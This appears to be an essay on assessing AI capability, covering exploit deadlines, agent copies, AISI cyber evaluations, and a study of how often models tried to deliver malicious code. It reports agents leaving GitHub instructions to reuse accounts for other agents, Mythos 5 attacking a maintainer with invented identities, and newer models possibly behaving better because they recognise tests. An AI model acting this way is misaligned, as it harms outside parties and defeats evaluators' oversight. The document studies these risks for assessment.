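Exploiting a flaw has a much stricter deadline. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) explains that details leaked before the planned announcement, and PHP's developers released patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the patches. A patch protects only the servers that install it, and it reveals which lines of code were at fault. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they used PHP and where to get the new version.

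Nobody has established how many of the attackers used AI or how many organisations they got into, but the case still shows what the deadline depends on. If AI helps attackers and programmers equally, the attack and the repair both arrive sooner, but the operators' search still takes about a day. Servers could therefore be exposed for a larger share of the time before they are repaired.

Persuading many people at once through conversation takes a lot of output. Suppose each conversation takes 5,000 tokens, including what the model reads. At its top speed, a chip running Mistral Large 4 could hold a million such conversations in about six days, while one clerk would need 155 million years to finish the first. A slow system could still reach a million people with one pamphlet, because printing more copies takes no further arithmetic, but answering each reader's objections would take a separate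 calculation. Those answers might still fail to persuade anyone, as Mythos 5's invented identities failed to persuade the maintainer.

| Task | On chips | By hand | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the Navier–Stokes result | 88 hours | 100 trillion years | The proof is still correct |
| Finding a software flaw | 1 hour (illustrative) | 1.1 trillion years | The description is correct, but the software is long gone |
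| Exploiting a flaw within four days | 1 hour (illustrative) | 1.1 trillion years | The attack fails |
| A million separate conversations | 6 days on one chip | 155 trillion years | Nobody is there to read the replies |

### Speed, copies and access

Smaller slowdowns are more relevant to real systems, and extra copies can make up for some of them. Suppose that a flaw stays open for T hours, an attempt to exploit it takes a fast machine t hours, and c copies of a machine k times slower work at once. Each copy finishes T/(k × t) attempts, rounded down, so together they finish

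N = c × ⌊T / (k × t)⌋.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses T = 96 hours, the four days between the first PHP attacks and the repairs, and assumes that each attempt takes two hours and that p is 1%.

| Slowdown | Copies | Finished attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 48 | 38% |
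| 10 times | 1 | 4 | 4% |
| 10 times | 12 | 48 | 38% |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

Twelve copies make up for a tenfold slowdown. After a hundredfold slowdown, each copy needs 200 hours for its first attempt, so even ten thousand copies can't make up for it unless they can divide a single attempt between them. The formula also overstates the attacker's chances, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

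Copies can also help one another. During the AISI exercise, one agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

The number of copies that the world's chips can run is growing quickly. *Our latest work*, by the computing research group Epoch AI, estimates that capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, based on chip sales and an index of how well each chip runs AI models. Computing power, measured as arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, grew by a factor of only 2.6. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a model, so a newer chip with faster memory can run more agents even if it does little more arithmetic per second.

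At that rate, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. If the attacker with 48 attempts in the table could make 4.6 times as many, the chance of at least one success would rise from 38% to 89%, even with the same weights and the same odds on each attempt. A judgement that a model is safe because it rarely succeeds can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

None of this matters if the agents can't reach anything. AISI had chosen to allow internet access. Anthropic describes four incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude found no other incidents as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, though the search could miss any that left no such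 signs.

Slowness protects least against harms that have no deadline. Aecipe for a poison is just as dangerous if it arrives months later, so running a model a thousand times slower would delay that harm without preventing it. An assessor who relies on slowness should therefore ask whether the harm requires the model to respond to an opponent in real time or only to produce a finished text.

### How assessors measure capability

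The simplest measure is the share of tasks a system completes. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI used "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of data, and longer simulations of attacks on a whole network. An agent passes a capture-the-flag challenge by submitting the right data, and the marker doesn't need to know how the agent found it.

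Repeated attempts show how reliable a system is. A later version of the same model completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

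The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether the task needs just one success or very few failures. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once. A machine that handles 97% of hospital prescriptions correctly has only a 74% chance of getting ten in a row right.

Task length is a third measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then estimates the length of task that a model completes about half the time. An "eight-hour time horizon" therefore refers to how long the tasks take a skilled person, though people could easily think it describes the model's speed. A clerk running the same weights by hand would have the same time horizon, as long as the tasks have no deadline.

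Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares METR's measure with an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and growth in METR's measure sped up by 40% from October 2024. The acceleration came around the time developers began releasing models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

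Slowness affects cost most. GPT-6 Astra solved physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* for less than three dollars each. A clerk working by hand at 15 dollars an hour would cost about four billion dollars for one token of Mistral Large 4. An assessor who asks only whether a system can do a task would rate the clerk and the chip equally, but one who asks what it can do for a thousand dollars would find that the clerk can't produce a single token.

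We can use any of these measures without settling what understanding is. Rapaport (2026) defends Turing on the ground that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. Assessing capability doesn't require us to decide even that, because if a model breaks into a server, the break-in has happened whether or not anyone considers the model intelligent.

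Questions about belief matter again when assessors predict behaviour outside a test. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed that the maintainer was simulated, it might behave well towards people it believed to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't observe beliefs directly, so they counted statements and compared them with actions. They found that a model's statement that an attack would harm someone was a poor guide to whether it would attack, which is informative under any theory of belief. They recommend that assessors treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

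### When the mechanism should change an estimate

We can predict specific failures from some facts about a system, such as how much text it can read at once, but not from the fact that every step is arithmetic. CraftGPT, the model inside Minecraft, takes in 64 tokens, so we know without testing it that it can't answer a question about something that came 100 tokens earlier.

A model's context limit does not always stop an agent built on it, because the agent can summarize its work and continue long after the context is full, though it loses anything the summary leaves out. Claude Opus 4.8 often reached its limit in AISI's simulated exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that it might have attacked more often in longer runs. An assessor aware of the limit should lower the estimate of what Opus 4.8 did in those tests, but also expect more from it once someone provides better summaries.

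Knowing how a model works can also correct expectations that people form from dealing with other people. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2024) warns that treating these systems as human can lead people to expect human-level performance on tasks where the systems fall short. Mythos 5 is an example that involves conduct rather than skill. Most people who say that an action would hurt a stranger are less likely to do it. But a language model works from different text when it answers a direct question than when it continues a long task, and training may shape its responses differently in the two cases. Someone who kept that in mind would have tested the model in both.

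Evidence that a model has memorised the answers to a test should lower the estimate of its capability most of all, because the score is then little guide to how it would do on new questions. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof is partly about such memorisation. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI programming tool. Buckmaster, whom Willison quotes, writes that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI replied that the model didn't look up user data and, by Buckmaster's account, didn't answer a second question about training.

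The proof is correct whether or not the model learned the approach from someone else's drafts. But if it did, it showed less ability to find an approach by itself, so the answer matters for predicting how it would do on a problem nobody had been working on.

### Whether tests overstate ability

Sceptics can accept every published score and still doubt that the scores are good evidence of how well a system does useful work. Test writers choose tasks that they can state exactly and mark quickly, and most jobs aren't like that. Test answers also end up in training text. Developers decide which successes to announce. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that it tried its agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and the September announcement was about one of them. Anyone who counted only that result would greatly overestimate how often the agents succeeded.

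The July incident gives sceptics some support. On a real project, a reviewer rejected Mythos 5's code, and a member of the public became suspicious and opened it in a sealed-off environment. A simulated network may contain no one who does either. AISI notes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people staying alert. But in the incidents Axios describes, the real world was easier than a test, since Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that had no password protection.

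Some sceptics go further. *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that nothing in how people train and use language models suggests that they can do any principled reasoning. This is a much better argument than "only arithmetic", because if it is right, the models should fail on new problems that need such reasoning. But GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations, which is hard to explain without some ability to reason, in the sense of working out new answers. This result doesn't remove the worries about choice of tasks and announcements, which are good reasons to discount a headline score and to look for the failures and the number of attempts behind it.

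Safety tests have the same weakness, and a good score on one can hide a danger. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also looked at the main reason each model gave when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
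|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. With more skill or an easier target, it might have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

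The newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.
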